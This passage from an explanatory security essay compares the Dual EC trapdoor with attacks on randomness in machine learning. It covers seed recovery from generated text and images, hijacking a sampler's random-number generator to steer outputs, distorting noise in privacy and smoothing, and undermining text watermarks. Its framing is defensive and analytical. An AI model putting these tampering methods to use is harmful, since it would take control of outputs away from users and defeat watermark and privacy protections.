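The last column comes from a separate sample of texts. It largely explains why code was the hardest, since a bracket or keyword that the model was almost certain to produce reveals nothing about the seed.

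The researchers could often recover the seed without the prompt too, though this depended heavily on the settings. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, they recovered none. At 0.7, they recovered fewer than half. At 1.1, with texts of 600 to 800 tokens, they recovered nearly all the seeds except those used to generate code.

Researchers can recover seeds from images as well. In the 2025 study, Mächtle and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which picks its seed from only 100,000 possibilities, and recovered every seed. They then collected 895 images from CivitAI and, for 95 percent of them, picked out the published seed from among 100,000 wrong ones. They suspect that someone had edited the remaining images or made them with a different generator.

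Their abstract states that about 95 percent of the seeds on CivitAI can be recovered in 140 minutes each. They did not measure this directly. They searched all 4.3 billion possible seeds for only 50 images, chosen because they already knew the noise came from PyTorch's CPU generator, and found the right seed for all 50.

The CivitAI seeds and prompts were already public, so the method reveals nothing new about those images. It could matter to people who sell prompts and keep them secret, because someone who knows an image's seed can reconstruct its prompt somewhat better. Mächtle and colleagues cite an estimate that the 50 top sellers on one marketplace sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months of 2022, for roughly $187,000 in total. Using a wrong seed lowered the researchers' scores by only 5 percent on average, although they call the correct seed essential for their method.

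Both studies recover seeds without anything like the Dual EC trapdoor, because there are few enough seeds to try them all. Anyone with the model and a suitable computer can do it. A longer seed would prevent this. For images, Mächtle and colleagues recommend 256-bit seeds and the cryptographic generator ChaCha20. In their measurements, ChaCha20 made drawing the noise about eight times slower, but that step takes at most 0.037 percent of the total time, so generating an image would take less than 0.3 percent longer. Hugging Face acknowledged their report and said it planned no immediate change.

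Alich and colleagues go further and recommend cryptographic generators wherever software needs random numbers, because uses that seemed harmless have often turned out to need security. The trade in prompts is a good example. Dahiya and colleagues and Prabhu and colleagues both raise the usual objection, that secure generators require more computation. Alich and colleagues answer that using one has a negligible effect on AI workloads overall. The strength of the objection depends largely on how many random numbers a program draws relative to its other work. It is weak for image generators, which draw few, and stronger for private training, where Mächtle and colleagues accept that generating random numbers can account for most of the computation.

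### Predicting numbers and choosing them

Someone who holds the Dual EC trapdoor can compute a server's next random number but cannot change it. In the toy version with powers of 5, the observer who saw the output 4 learned that the next state was 18, but could not make it 9. In the hijacking attacks, the attacker supplies the numbers and does not need to predict anything.

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality, which means outsiders cannot learn something, and integrity, which means they cannot alter it. Dual EC threatened the confidentiality of keys and messages, while a replaced sampler threatens the integrity of a model's output. In the image paper, You and colleagues write that quantum random numbers have long been used to keep cryptographic keys confidential, whereas their own defence protects the integrity of the numbers that reach the model, "a fundamentally different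 security objective".

The text paper is less precise. A diagram caption describes an adversary who knows the seed, can therefore predict the next draw, and can force it into the segment that selects the target token. The attack succeeds because the attacker's software returns a different number, and knowing the draw does not help with that.

Dahiya and colleagues studied another kind of attack on integrity, in which the attacker shifts the distribution of the random numbers rather than predicting or choosing individual ones. They point out that cryptography requires numbers that are hard to predict, while machine learning requires numbers that follow the right distribution. A generator can have either property without the other. The Mersenne Twister is easy to predict but has an excellent distribution. A physical source that produced only positive noise could be impossible to predict but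 would still ruin randomised smoothing.

| | Dual EC | Hijacked image or text generation | Altered noise in randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Knowledge of later numbers | A choice of numbers | A distorted distribution |
| What the victim loses | Secret keys and messages | Control over the output | A correct safety margin |
| Does the generator follow its specification? | Yes | No | No |
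| Effect of publishing the seed | Exposes the keys | Lets others repeat the run and compare | Lets others repeat the run and compare |

The last row matters most for defenders. Operators can usually publish an image generator's seed so that outsiders can recompute its output, whereas publishing an encryption program's seed to show that nobody tampered with it would give away the keys. Keeping a sampler's seed secret, as one would in cryptography, makes it harder for outsiders to check that nobody replaced the random number generator.

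An attacker who supplies the random numbers also knows them, but an attacker who can only predict them cannot choose them. Replacing the generator in an encryption product could therefore let an attacker read traffic, as the Dual EC trapdoor could, but that trapdoor would not let its holder choose the images or words a model produces. The Dual EC case is evidence that people with enough influence can weaken a widely used generator. Evidence that anyone can steer a generative model has to come from the hijacking experiments.

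### What a reader of the code can find

Anyone could read the Dual EC specification, and Shumow and Ferguson found the possible trapdoor by doing so. But reading it could not reveal the number d, or whether anyone had it. The published attacks on machine learning consist of ordinary code that returns the wrong numbers. They contain no public-key trapdoor, and a competent programmer who found the code could see what it does.

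Dahiya et al. made each of their alterations in one function of NumPy's source code. You et al. write that hijacking an image generator takes only a few lines of code, which they argue an attacker could easily hide in a large program. This is plausible, given that several experienced researchers overlooked the bug in Juniper's code.

You et al. go too far when they call the image attack "inherently undetectable". Their supporting comparison covers audits of a model's weights and filters on its inputs and outputs, but not checks on the rest of the software, such as comparing the installed files with the official release. Their own recommendations include security audits of the software supply chain and tools that verify a generator's behaviour while it runs.

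Finding a backdoor in a model's sampling would also prove more than finding the one in Dual EC did. After 2007, NIST could still say it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. Someone who finds a sampling function that always returns the same noise can demonstrate the tampering by running it. A fixed seed is weaker evidence, since Keras uses one by default, but code that ignores the user's seed is hard to explain innocently.

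Anyone who finds the code can often exploit it too, because they can read and use a seed written into the program. None of these demonstrations gives the attacker the exclusive access that a kleptographic backdoor gives its maker.

### One standard and many frameworks

Dual EC reached products through official channels. Its sponsors spent years getting it through several standards committees, but after that the rules helped them, because a product certified for Dual EC had to use the published points.

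In machine learning, no authority requires developers to use a particular generator, and Prabhu et al. found no consensus among frameworks on how to choose seeds or which outside libraries to rely on. An attacker would have to get altered software onto victims' machines. You et al. list packages with misleading names, tampered container images (ready-made bundles of software) and scripts on model-sharing sites as possible routes. Each altered item reaches only the people who install it, and most of them could have avoided it by using the official release.

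This variety limits the damage from any one compromise, but less than one might expect from the number of frameworks, because many programs rely on PyTorch or NumPy underneath, as the 32-bit seed limit shows. An intruder who got into the official source code of such a library, as one did at Juniper, could reach far more people than a misleadingly named package would.

The lack of a standard in machine learning also makes review harder. Gjøsteen, Schoenmakers, Sidorenko, Shumow and Ferguson could all examine the same published document, and their findings applied to every product that followed it. Reviewers in machine learning have to start again with each framework and often with each version.

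Dahiya and colleagues want official standards for randomness in machine learning. A standard that prescribed a particular generator would make many users depend on its designer, as the Dual EC standard did. Prescribing tests for Gaussian noise and other common distributions would carry less risk, because a test does not supply anyone's random numbers. Such tests could not detect a trapdoor, but a trapdoor is a minor concern where the numbers are not secret.

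### Where the random numbers must stay secret

The comparison with Dual EC is much closer for some machine learning systems, because they depend on secret random numbers. The clearest case is differential privacy, although it usually adds noise during training rather than generation.

Suppose that a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease without revealing whether any particular person is among them. If the true number is 100, it might add random noise of 3.2 and publish 103.2. Formally, a method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

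P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier with a given person in the data than without. But these probabilities come entirely from the noise. Someone who can compute the 3.2 subtracts it and gets exactly 100, and the guarantee is worthless against that person.

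Predicting the noise is enough to cause harm here, as predicting encryption keys was, so a generator that its designer could secretly predict would be a serious threat. Ordinary weaknesses are the more immediate problem. Of the six privacy and federated-learning libraries that Prabhu and colleagues examined, only Opacus and Diffprivlib can draw their noise from a cryptographic generator. TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy do not warn users that their generators are insecure. FedML-AI uses the Mersenne Twister for some of its noise, and users cannot change this without editing the source code.

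Watermarks for generated text also rely on secret values. In one common design, the software seeds a random number generator with a secret key and the preceding words, and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Someone who has the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that and almost certainly carries the watermark.

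The watermark's key has to stay secret, and the generator has to be uncompromised both when the model produces text and when someone checks it. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) calls Dual EC the "canonical example of a backdoored generator deployed at scale" and reports that replacing the generator can undermine what a watermark is supposed to prove.

A third use is steganography, which hides a message inside text or images that look ordinary. Several recent schemes do this with a generative model and a secret seed that the sender and receiver share. Anyone who recovers the seed may be able to find the message. Mächtle and colleagues conclude from their experiments on text that keeping the prompt secret probably does not protect the seed. But their method has to try every possible seed, so it does not threaten a scheme with a 128-bit secret.

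They also show that the seed itself can be a hidden 32-bit message, and they relate this to kleptography, with the sampler's random numbers serving as a nonce. The mathematics is similar, but the sender here picks the seed deliberately and wants the receiver to find it, whereas the user of a kleptographic device doesn't know that it is leaking anything.
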